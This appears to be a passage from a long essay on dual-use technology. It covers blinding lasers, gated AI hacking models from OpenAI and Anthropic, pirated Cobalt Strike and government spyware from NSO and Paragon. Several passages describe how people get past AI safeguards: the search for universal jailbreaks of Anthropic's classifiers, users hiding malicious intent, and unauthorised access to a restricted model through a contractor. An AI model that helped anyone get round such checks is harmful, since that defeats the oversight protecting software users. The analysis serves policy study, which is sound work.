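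Two laser weapons close to sale in 1995 show how much the sales test depends on the maker's description. Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a portable laser with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main applications. In the United States, Lockheed-Sanders described the main objective of its rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System as detecting, jamming and suppressing optical equipment, but it could also be used to blind a person permanently at distances of up to a kilometre. Norinco's laser fails the sales test and the American one passes, although both raise concern under the use test.

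The US Army stopped its programme on 5 October 1995, while the talks were still going on. The Pentagon explained in a briefing that the system did not fit with the ban on lasers intended to blind. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its weapon too. Doswald-Beck took these decisions as a sign that states were following the protocol's aim and not exploiting its exception for lasers aimed at optics. That evidence covered the first few months and came from governments that had just helped to write the rule. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) entered into force on 30 July 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it.

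Some opponents of the ban on blinding laser weapons had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. That is a serious argument if only the amount of harm matters, since a soldier may lawfully shoot the same enemy. States still banned the weapon, with no exception for disciplined armies or vetted buyers, but they did not ban its production. Ten states wanted to, but four objected that this would need verification, and the chairman thought the checks would have to be intrusive. Inspectors can see that a company is making lasers much more easily than they can establish what each laser is for.

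### Mixed purposes and flattering descriptions

The protocol's rule that one forbidden function is enough is workable for software, even though a general model can do thousands of things and some of them are harmful. This is because a function is something the designers built in. A range-finder can blind people, but blinding is not one of its functions. Similarly, a model that can write a convincing threat is a tool for threatening people only if its developer trained it or sells it for that.

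Judging each function separately also helps, as with the image editor that can undress strangers in photos. The developer has to defend the whole product only if it cannot remove the bad function without losing the good ones.

Makers can also change how they describe a tool, usually by saying it is for "public safety" or "defence". These terms name goals but leave out what the tool does to people to achieve them. A maker of thumbscrews could say that they prevent crime. Defence could mean repairing one's own server or disabling somebody else's. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same ambiguity because it allows work on dangerous agents for protective purposes. A description specific enough to test includes what the tool does, to whom, and whether they have agreed to it.

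Doswald-Beck's discussion of binoculars is a useful check on such descriptions. A laser fired at someone's binoculars would do nothing to the binoculars but would blind the person holding them. A state might still claim that it was attacking only the binoculars, because the protocol tolerates incidental blindness from lasers that armies use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck concludes that this blindness would be deliberate and direct, so the exception for incidental effects could not excuse it.

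A tool's harm is a means to its stated purpose, and not a side effect, if the tool could not achieve that purpose without it. The pain of a thumbscrew is a means because the device produces no confession without it. Eye injury from a laser range-finder is a side effect, since the device measures distance equally well when nobody is looking towards it. A harmful means may still be justified, as when a prison protects the public by confining someone, but the maker then has to defend the harm itself and cannot call it a side effect.

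A second check is to compare the label with the technical facts. Doswald-Beck noticed that trade articles in the early 1990s tended to describe anti-personnel lasers as dazzling their targets, and pointed out that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. For a hacking model labelled "defensive", the equivalent evidence is in the training record and the sales list. We would expect a developer whose real aim is defence to reward the model for finding and repairing flaws. If the developer also rewards the model for staying hidden in a victim's network, it should explain why. It may have a good reason, because testers sometimes imitate a stealthy attacker to see whether the network owner's staff notice, but then its customers should be such testers. Selling the tool to anyone with a credit card undermines the claim that it is for authorised testers.

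### A rule for separating the two objections

A capability is open to a purpose objection if an honest, competent user, whom even the strictest access control would admit, would wrong someone by using it for the job its maker built it to do. Access controls do not answer that objection. If the intended use wrongs nobody, and harm comes only when others get hold of the tool or approved users turn it to another job, the objection is to misuse. Access controls are then the right kind of answer, although they may be too weak to be sufficient.

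The result depends on identifying the job correctly, and the four tests can be put in a rough order for that.

1. Begin with optimisation, because design choices and training records are harder to dress up than statements of intent.
2. Use the maker's intentions and sales material to interpret that evidence. If the maker promises customers a wrongful use, the promise is enough, even if the product was not optimised for it.
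3. Compare the result with what customers actually do. An occasional crime leaves the purpose as it was. If harmful use dominates, and the maker knows this and goes on supplying the product unchanged, treat that use as part of the job.
4. Judge separable functions one at a time. A single wrongful function that the maker built in or promoted is enough for a purpose objection to that function.

The third step is the most disputable, because it treats something the maker may sincerely regret as a purpose. But a maker who keeps selling a product for the income from a harmful use has adopted that use, much as later manufacturers of dynamite adopted uses Nobel had not intended. Until then, foreseeable harm is a reason for precautions, and sometimes for not releasing the product, but it is not what the product is for.

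A capability has an objectionable purpose if even a conscientious person would wrong someone by using it as intended. A thumbscrew has such a purpose because it wrongs its victim no matter how conscientious the interrogator is. A careful cook wrongs nobody with a kitchen knife, so the possibility of stabbings is an objection to misuse of the knife, not to its purpose. The same is true of the risks from a general-purpose model, or from one fine-tuned to help people test systems with permission. A model trained and sold for breaking into strangers' computers and stealing their savings has an objectionable purpose, because even a customer who used it exactly as intended would be stealing.

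The rule does not determine whether a use wrongs anyone. Some people think that scanning the faces in a crowd wrongs the passers-by even when an honest police officer does it under a lawful order, and others disagree. A promise to sell only to honest officers does not answer the first group's objection, so the seller has to argue that the scanning itself is permissible.

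## Cyber tools and what identity checks can verify

A person who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in, and most of the work is the same either way. Repairing one's own software wrongs nobody, so the seller of a flaw-finding tool, unlike the seller of a face scanner, does not have to defend what honest customers do with it. Complaints about such tools are mostly about misuse, and access controls are the right kind of answer to them. Whether the controls are enough depends on the containment premise, that they will keep the tool well enough with people who use it permissibly. The American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both used such controls for most of 2026, so there is now evidence about what the controls check and how people get past them.

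### Why developers gate cyber tools by user

The researcher Toby Shevlane described the general approach in a 2022 paper and called it "structured access". Shevlane proposed that developers should let people interact with a model at arm's length, usually through a cloud service, instead of publishing it for anyone to copy. The developer must then limit what people can do with the model and stop them from modifying it to remove those limits. The approach favours hosted models because nobody can stop people from modifying a model on their own computers.

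Whoever hosts a model still has to decide which requests to answer. A filter that checks only the words of a request cannot tell a defender from an attacker, just as it cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a bioterrorist when both ask the same question about viral proteins. Advocates of giving dual-use answers only to verified users want to also consider facts from outside the conversation, such as who is asking and whom they work for.

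Supporters of *differential access* want developers to go further and favour defenders. In a version that policy researchers set out in 2025, a developer would promote low-risk cyber tools to everybody, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. It would choose those defenders by how securely they can handle the tool and how many other people depend on them. Supporters concede that determined attackers may steal a comparable tool, build one or use a freely downloadable model, so withholding a tool from everyone can leave defenders worse off than attackers.

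Access controls of this kind only have to last long enough for defenders to use their head start, so the speed of repairs matters as much as the quality of the vetting. Differential access also favours large organisations with good security staff over places like a rural hospital that could not keep a dangerous tool secure. Supporters reply that a developer can prioritise software suppliers, whose repairs protect the hospital too.

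### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that the risk of a cyber capability depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. The company said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and hoped that identity verification would supply objective criteria. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then admitting only about 40 organisations to its strongest model. Tarre's *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (2026) listed Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the participants OpenAI had named.

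An individual applicant shows a government ID and goes through know-your-customer checks run by a company called Persona. An organisation goes through the equivalent checks for businesses. These checks establish identity and, for an organisation, that it exists and has somebody who can act for it, so a criminal with a genuine passport and no record would pass.

Applicants also have to declare a use. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that reviewers may ask which defensive work the applicant plans, and weigh the intended use along with identity, risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell access. The contract requires the customer to warrant that its answers are true, treats a false answer as a material breach, and makes the customer cover what OpenAI owes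 others because of misuse. OpenAI can also suspend access at its sole discretion. These terms do little to help OpenAI detect a false answer, though they let it punish the customer if one is discovered.

Approval places the customer in a tier, which determines how much the model will do. In April the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse programs without their source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it was meant to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 but not much more skilled. GPT-5.5-Cyber is therefore a real example of the fine-tuned model discussed earlier, whose foreseeable use depended on who received it.

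By November OpenAI had renamed the scheme Daybreak Access and split it into a Blue tier, where it tells most companies to start, and a Red tier for more advanced authorised work. Red customers still need separate approval for the newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits both tiers to internal security work by a customer's own staff. The permissive settings are off until an administrator turns them on for named groups or projects.

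Since 1 September 2026 individual members have had to log in with a passkey held on a physical device, and those without one return to the standard level of access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes between the identity check, which ties a real person to an account, and the passkey, which protects the account afterwards. A thief who tricks a member into giving up a password therefore can't log in with it, but a dishonest member can still lend out the device or type in a friend's requests.

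Once a customer starts work, OpenAI can observe their behaviour. Its safeguards block activity such as stealing login details, hiding inside a network or attacking someone else's system, even for approved customers. It may also restrict access that leaves it with no record of requests, because it wants to see who is using its permissive models and why. But the requests usually don't show whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. OpenAI acknowledged this in May when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users target and whether their work is authorised. OpenAI also says on its current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

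### Anthropic's single model with two names

Anthropic first gave access to a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which uses Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had not released, to find and repair flaws in important software. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, most of them providers of critical infrastructure. Each had to meet Anthropic's security standards before it could use the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that many others had lobbied for a place.

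A week later the company released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners. Fable came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 ran without the cyber classifiers. The general release came less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

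An American export-control order interrupted access in June, and *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the order had been partly lifted. Anthropic kept the Fable and Mythos names for version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described Mythos as still limited to vetted partners.

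The arrangement gives approved users access to the skill through vetting, and everyone else would have to defeat the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short first attempt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use one at scale.

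Since October the way in has been the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements.

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission in order to test them, and covers up to 75 people. Applicants need outside evidence, such as an accreditation, a recent credit for discovering a flaw, or staff with recognised certificates. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.
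- Specialized Access covers up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Applicants at every tier describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. For the Red Team tier, these controls include background checks and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic logs most members' use of the models to look for misuse. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, as well as any request with a stated malicious intent, though people can avoid breaking this last rule by hiding their intent.

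In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, compares the scheme to banking rules. Banks must tie a verified identity to each account and then carry out due diligence on what the customer does. The Anthropic scheme clearly does the first. The second is harder for an AI developer, which usually sees only the part of a security test that involves its model, whereas a bank handles the payment itself and can compare it with the customer's ordinary business.

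### What passes every check

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | The applicant is a real, named person | The person's honesty |
| Business registration | The organisation exists | Who inside it will use the model |
| Accreditations and past reports | The team has a professional record | What it will test next |
| Description of planned work | What the applicant has declared | Whether the declaration is true |
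| Hardware passkey | The person logging in holds the right device | Whose requests that person is entering |
| Filters and logs | What the user asks and the model does | Whether the target's owner agreed |

None of these checks shows that the declared use is morally right. A telephone company in a police state might want to secure the system it uses to intercept dissidents' calls. It exists, owns the system and employs qualified engineers, and the work is purely defensive. The company could answer every question truthfully and do exactly what it promised. To refuse it, a developer would need a rule about interception or about the country, which better identity checks would not provide.

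Some of Anthropic's rules come closer to judging a purpose. In the October edition of its guidance, Anthropic says that organisations whose main business is outside defence may not qualify. It also considers applicants' legal environment and whether someone could compel them to hand over access. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It says they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capability, which is a concern about containment rather than a judgement that their work is wrong.

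For most security testing, though, the owner's permission is much of what makes the test morally acceptable, as a model's signed release would be for the swimwear company. A developer could come close to verifying that a test is permissible by checking with the owner directly. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already do something similar when they ask an applicant to place a particular code on the site, which only someone who controls it can do. An AI developer could require the same before its model attacked a live server. This would not help when a researcher looks for flaws in a copy of somebody else's program at home, because no server is involved, and any flaw found would be just as useful against everyone who runs the program.

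In August Anthropic began to address that difficulty by limiting what people receive. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access to the model, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only a suggested repair or an alert. Anthropic's code-scanning product and some partners' tools now run Mythos in the background on a fixed task, which restricts how the model is used and requires less trust in the user. But a suggested repair also reveals where the flaw is, so the product could still help an attacker who got it to scan other people's code.

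### What Glasswing found, and how much of it anyone fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026 the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

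Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. It explained that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that many volunteers were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

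In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but called it strange that so few had led to a patch. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw endangers whoever runs the software, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of the results. Gated release generally has this drawback, because only people the developer admits can test the model. There was at least some independent evidence of Mythos Preview's skill, as the UK institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks.

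A better challenge to Glasswing's figures questions the necessity premise, that nothing less dangerous would do the same good. Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, had helped companies patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In April OpenAI said its own scanning tool had helped fix over 3,000 serious flaws. Anthropic pointed out that companies were fixing their own code, which is faster than working through volunteers, so the figures don't show that Opus 4.7 was the better model. But they do suggest that a lot of repair work doesn't need a gated model. The case for giving Mythos even to approved users therefore rests on the flaws that weaker models miss, and the total number of flaws it found overstates its contribution.

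A large collection of unrepaired flaws also creates a risk. In May Anthropic held 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported, plus thousands that nobody had checked. Someone who stole that list would not need the model to find them. Containment therefore includes securing the findings, and the list grows whenever a gated tool finds flaws faster than they are repaired.

### Leaks, pirated copies and resold accounts

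Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, partly through one member's job as a contractor. They had reportedly not used it for attacks, but still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating the report, which concerned one of its outside suppliers.

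Checks on partner companies would not have stopped this, because the people involved never applied. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of employees across the 40 or so organisations probably had access, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. A rough calculation supports him. If 5,000 people can use a tool and each has a 1-in-50,000 chance of leaking it over a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5%, just below the 9.8% at which the imaginary tool A stopped being worth its risk. With 10,000 people, it is about 18%.

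However, the comparison with tool A overstates the damage. The chat group got into a service that Anthropic runs, and Anthropic can close an account or a route into its servers. It could not recall a stolen copy of the model. Restricting the model to an API therefore makes a leak much less harmful, provided the developer notices it.

Vetting buyers may not keep a tool from criminals once customers hold copies of it, as the history of Cobalt Strike shows. Raphael Mudge, an American security specialist, released the program in 2012 for professional testers who imitate an intruder already inside a network. Its makers vet buyers before selling them a licence, but criminals circulated cracked copies for years and used them to prepare ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. In April 2023 Microsoft linked ransomware groups that used such copies to more than 68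 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

A few days earlier, an American court had allowed Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, the program's current owner, to disrupt the servers criminals were using. In June 2024 police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, flagged 690 internet addresses running illegal copies, and service providers had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week, according to Europol. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years.

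The fall is an achievement, and it came from pursuing the people who ran pirated copies, a decade after the product went on sale. Better vetting of buyers would have contributed little, because the criminals were not buyers. The piracy does not show that Cobalt Strike should not exist, since licensed testers used it as intended throughout. A critic could still reasonably argue that the benefit to testers was too small to justify the attacks on hospitals, and Fortra's enforcement figures are directly relevant to that argument.

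Hosted models can leak in a similar way if an approved user sells or lends out an account. OpenAI makes customers responsible for everything done with their credentials and requires them to report suspected unauthorised use at once. Those terms help when a thief uses an honest customer's account, but a customer who sells access will not report it.

Attackers can also avoid the access controls by using a freely downloadable model. As long as such models are weaker than the ones behind the controls, the controls still keep those attackers from using the stronger models. Attacks might have been much harder to stop if everyone had been able to use an unrestricted Mythos since April. No one can directly measure what would have happened, so the controls' effect on attackers is hard to establish.

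### Removing the skill instead

A developer can also try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This matters most to developers that let anyone download their models, since they cannot check users. Leaving the skill out is difficult because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming ability, which the developer wants to keep.

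Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7, according to a headline in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. The model helped companies patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so it was still useful for repairs.

Removing a skill from a model gives a thief, a reseller and a dishonest employee a weaker tool, which no access control can do, so the containment premise matters less. But defenders get the weaker tool too, and someone who has downloaded the model can try to train the missing material back in. A classifier such as Fable's leaves the skill intact for approved users, but anyone who gets around it also gets the full skill.

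Whether it is better to restrict access to a capability or remove it depends partly on how closely its good and bad uses are connected. Repairing software and attacking it both require finding the flaw, so removing enough of the capability to stop attackers would also stop defenders. But a developer can remove an image editor's undressing function and lose little of value.

### How much a gate is worth when the purpose is acceptable

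For cyber tools, gating mainly gives defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders can report, repair and install fixes. With a nine-month lead and, as Commey assumes, a constant rate of progress, defenders would close about 78% of the flaws before the lead runs out if each flaw takes six months on average to go from discovery to an installed repair, and about 31% if it takes two years. A developer that can no longer improve its vetting may still do a lot of good by paying for repairs. Anthropic seems to have reached this conclusion, since in August it offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

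A gate also makes attackers' work harder and gives investigators a name when an approved user does something wrong. These benefits are small against a foreign intelligence service, which can steal access or build its own tool, but they matter against the much larger number of ordinary criminals, many of whom will take an easier route if one exists. The containment premise therefore seems plausible for hosted cyber models, at least against most criminals and for a limited period. It was much weaker for Cobalt Strike, because customers had the program itself.

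These benefits all depend on the admitted users doing something acceptable. An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks with full authority under its own country's law can prove its identity, describe its work accurately and protect its passkeys better than almost any other customer. OpenAI's terms for government customers still exclude the agency because they forbid offensive operations and unauthorised access. OpenAI made that choice about the use itself, before checking anyone's identity, and another company could run the same checks and sell to the agency.

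## Surveillance tools sold only to vetted governments

Several companies sell phone spyware and say they sell it only to vetted government agencies. A police force or intelligence service secretly installs this software on someone's phone to read what is there. The two best-known sellers, both founded in Israel, are NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, and Paragon Solutions, which makes Graphite. When critics call these products dangerous, both companies reply that they choose their customers carefully. That reply relies on the hands premise, that the serious objection to a tool is that the wrong people would use it. But most of the alleged abusers of Pegasus and Graphite are governments that the companies had approved.

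Police want spyware because WhatsApp and similar apps encrypt messages all the way from the sender's phone to the recipient's, so officers who tap the line learn very little. Spyware reads the messages on the phone itself. Older attacks needed the target to tap a link, but a *zero-click* attack works without the target doing anything, by exploiting a flaw in an app that processes incoming data automatically. In the attack that researchers traced to Paragon, the operator added the target to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file, which infected the phone as WhatsApp processed it.

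NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) defends the company's spyware as the targeted alternative to mass surveillance or a "back door" into everyone's encryption. On most views of policing, a detective who reads a kidnapper's messages under a warrant wrongs nobody, so spyware of this kind has a defensible purpose.

NSO's comparison of Pegasus to a traditional wiretap is less convincing, because a wiretap records calls while the warrant runs, but spyware can also copy years of stored messages. Krzysztof Brejza was running an opposition election campaign in Poland when the country's anti-corruption bureau infected his phone with Pegasus. He told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the operators got 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast doctored versions of them. NSO says Pegasus cannot alter data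 on a phone, but an agency can edit its own copies.

### How a seller vets a government

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* gives an unusually detailed account of how a spyware company chooses its buyers. NSO then had 60 customers in 40 countries. Intelligence agencies made up 51% of the customers, police forces 38% and armed forces 11%. NSO also had a list of more than 55 countries it would not sell to.

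For other countries, NSO calculated a score from ratings of human rights, corruption and the rule of law published by organisations such as Freedom House and Transparency International. It then graded the proposed deal from A to D according to the product, the type of agency, the number of phones and the length of the contract. NSO combined the score and the grade to assign a level of risk. For riskier deals, it hired investigators and obtained a legal opinion on local law.

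A five-member committee could veto NSO's riskiest sales, but all five members worked for or advised either NSO or Novalpina, the investment firm that backed it. Under Britain's radiation rules, a minister with that kind of connection would have to leave the decision to someone else.

NSO also needs an export licence from Israel, Bulgaria or Cyprus, and said the Israeli defence ministry had refused quite a few applications. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, disputes that licensing is much of a safeguard. She told The Record (*Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*) that Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. An export licence shows that the exporting state accepts the sale, but that state may care more about its relations with the buyer than about the buyer's critics.

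The last control is the contract, in which customers promise to use Pegasus only against serious crime and terrorism, to get whatever warrant their law requires for each use, and not to target people for their political opinions. The licence caps the number of phones they can target. Customers must keep tamper-proof logs and show them to NSO if it investigates a complaint, and NSO can suspend or disconnect any customer that refuses.

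Nearly all of these checks happen before the spyware is in use. NSO says it doesn't operate Pegasus and cannot see whom its customers target. It admitted in 2021 that it had not worked out whether any technical measure could stop customers from targeting vulnerable groups.

The Wire, an Indian news site, pointed out that NSO nonetheless issues specific denials about who was targeted. In 2021, for example, the company said nobody had used its technology to monitor the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The two positions are compatible if NSO checked a customer's logs after an allegation, but outsiders cannot see the logs to verify its denials.

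### NSO Group's record

NSO said that by mid-2021 it had turned down more than $300 million in sales on human-rights grounds, and that it rejected about 15% of new opportunities for Pegasus in the year to April 2021. It also said it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse and dropped five more over human-rights concerns, at an estimated cost of over $100 million. TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* reports NSO's claim that it suspended or terminated six more customers in 2022 and 2023, losing $57 million.

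These figures are evidence that the vetting has some effect but still lets abusers through. Of 70 customers (the 60 NSO still had and the ten it had dropped), five, or about one in 14, passed the checks and then misused Pegasus badly enough for NSO to disconnect them. The true share could be lower, because some customers must have left for other reasons, or higher, because NSO can only act on misuse it hears about.

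NSO usually hears about misuse from outsiders. Of the 12 reports of misuse it reviewed in 2020, all but one came from external whistleblowers, journalists or campaign groups. It investigated five, of which one led to a termination, two led to extra safeguards, and two were still open. It dropped the other seven because they lacked information or had nothing to do with its product.

NSO also said that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of customers' uses of Pegasus over three years. But this counts only allegations, and most targets of spyware never learn about it. If only one wrongly targeted person in ten found out and complained, an allegation rate of 0.5% would mean that 5% of uses were wrongful.

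Less than three weeks after NSO published these numbers, an international group of news organisations began publishing the Pegasus Project. The journalism non-profit Forbidden Stories and Amnesty International had obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected as people of interest. Amnesty's laboratory examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37.

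NSO denied that the numbers on the list were its customers' targets, and a number's presence there doesn't prove that anybody attacked the phone. The forensic traces found on 37 of the 67 phones examined are much better evidence, but those phones were not a random sample, so the same rate can't be assumed for the rest of the list. OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds* quotes the company's lawyers as saying that NSO had shut down customers' systems several times and would do so again.

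In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply it. The department found that NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials. The listing restricted NSO's suppliers but didn't require NSO to change how it chose customers.

WhatsApp sued NSO over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 of its users. NSO argued that because it worked for foreign governments, it shared their immunity from American lawsuits, but the US Supreme Court let the case go ahead in January 2023. The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, later rejected NSO's defence that only its customers controlled the spyware, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. At a 2025 hearing, NSO's lawyer named Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan among the governments accused of the attack (Franceschi-Bicchierai,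 2025, *NSO Group lawyer names spyware customers in 2019 WhatsApp hack lawsuit*).

In October 2025 Judge Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users and cut the jury's punitive damages, which she thought excessive, from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The injunction covers all of NSO's customers, however well vetted, because Hamilton was protecting the privacy that WhatsApp promises its users.

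Enforcing the court order against NSO has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, citing 23 new accounts that one of its investigators had linked to NSO's testing. Judge Hamilton refused in October. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, she found that WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by giving so little detail. WhatsApp had held back because the details would help spyware companies avoid detection. To prove one breach, an outsider may therefore have to reveal information that makes later breaches harder to detect.

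By then NSO had also stopped publishing the figures that let outsiders judge its vetting. Its transparency report of 7 January 2026 omitted the number of customers it had, the number it had refused and the number it had dropped, and NSO did not supply them when TechCrunch asked.

### Paragon and the promise to sell only to democracies

Paragon, founded in 2019, presented itself as a careful alternative to NSO. An executive told Forbes in 2021 that the company would never sell to authoritarian or non-democratic governments. Its spyware, Graphite, reportedly gives access to a phone's messaging apps, whereas NSO's Pegasus takes over the whole device. If NSO's trouble came from selling to the wrong countries, Paragon's policy should have prevented similar trouble.

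On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. The Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* reports that 61 of them were in Europe, including seven in Italy. Those targeted included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who founded a group that rescues migrants in the Mediterranean. All three had reason to think the Italian government disliked their work.

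Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research laboratory that had helped WhatsApp find the attack, examined the three men's Android phones for a trace that it believes only Graphite leaves. Its report, *Virtue or Vice?*, lists traces from seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025 on Caccia's phone, and from 23 December on Casarini's. The researchers found none on Cancellato's phone, but warned that Android logs are patchy and that the absence of traces did not rule out an infection.

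The Italian government's account changed several times that February. On the 6th it denied knowledge of the affair. On the 12th a minister confirmed that Italy was a customer, and on the 14th the government said that it and Paragon had agreed to suspend the system. On the 19th it told parliament that anything it had not already disclosed was classified.

In June Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, reported that the services had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia and that the surveillance was lawful. The activists dispute the reasons given for it. The committee found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato. Within days, Citizen Lab announced that Graphite had also infected the iPhones of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist, and a prominent European journalist who wished to remain anonymous. It attributed both attacks to the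 same Paragon customer.

Paragon said it had offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system on Cancellato. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* reports that the intelligence services refused because they thought a check of their logs by a private foreign company would be invasive, expose confidential data and damage their standing with allied services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*, Copasir said it had asked for direct access to the company's databases instead.

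Reuters' *Italy and Israeli Paragon part ways after spyware affair* reported that the two sides also gave conflicting accounts of how the contract ended. Paragon said it had terminated its Italian contracts because the authorities would not allow the check. Italian officials said both sides had agreed to end the relationship on 12 April, with no accusation of wrongdoing. Paragon's power to cut off an abusive customer was one of its main safeguards, and the conflicting accounts leave outsiders unable to tell whether it used that power.

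Paragon signed a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in September 2024. The White House paused the contract within two weeks to review whether it complied with a 2023 order limiting the government's use of commercial spyware. The American investment firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon that December, and the agency lifted the pause in August 2025.

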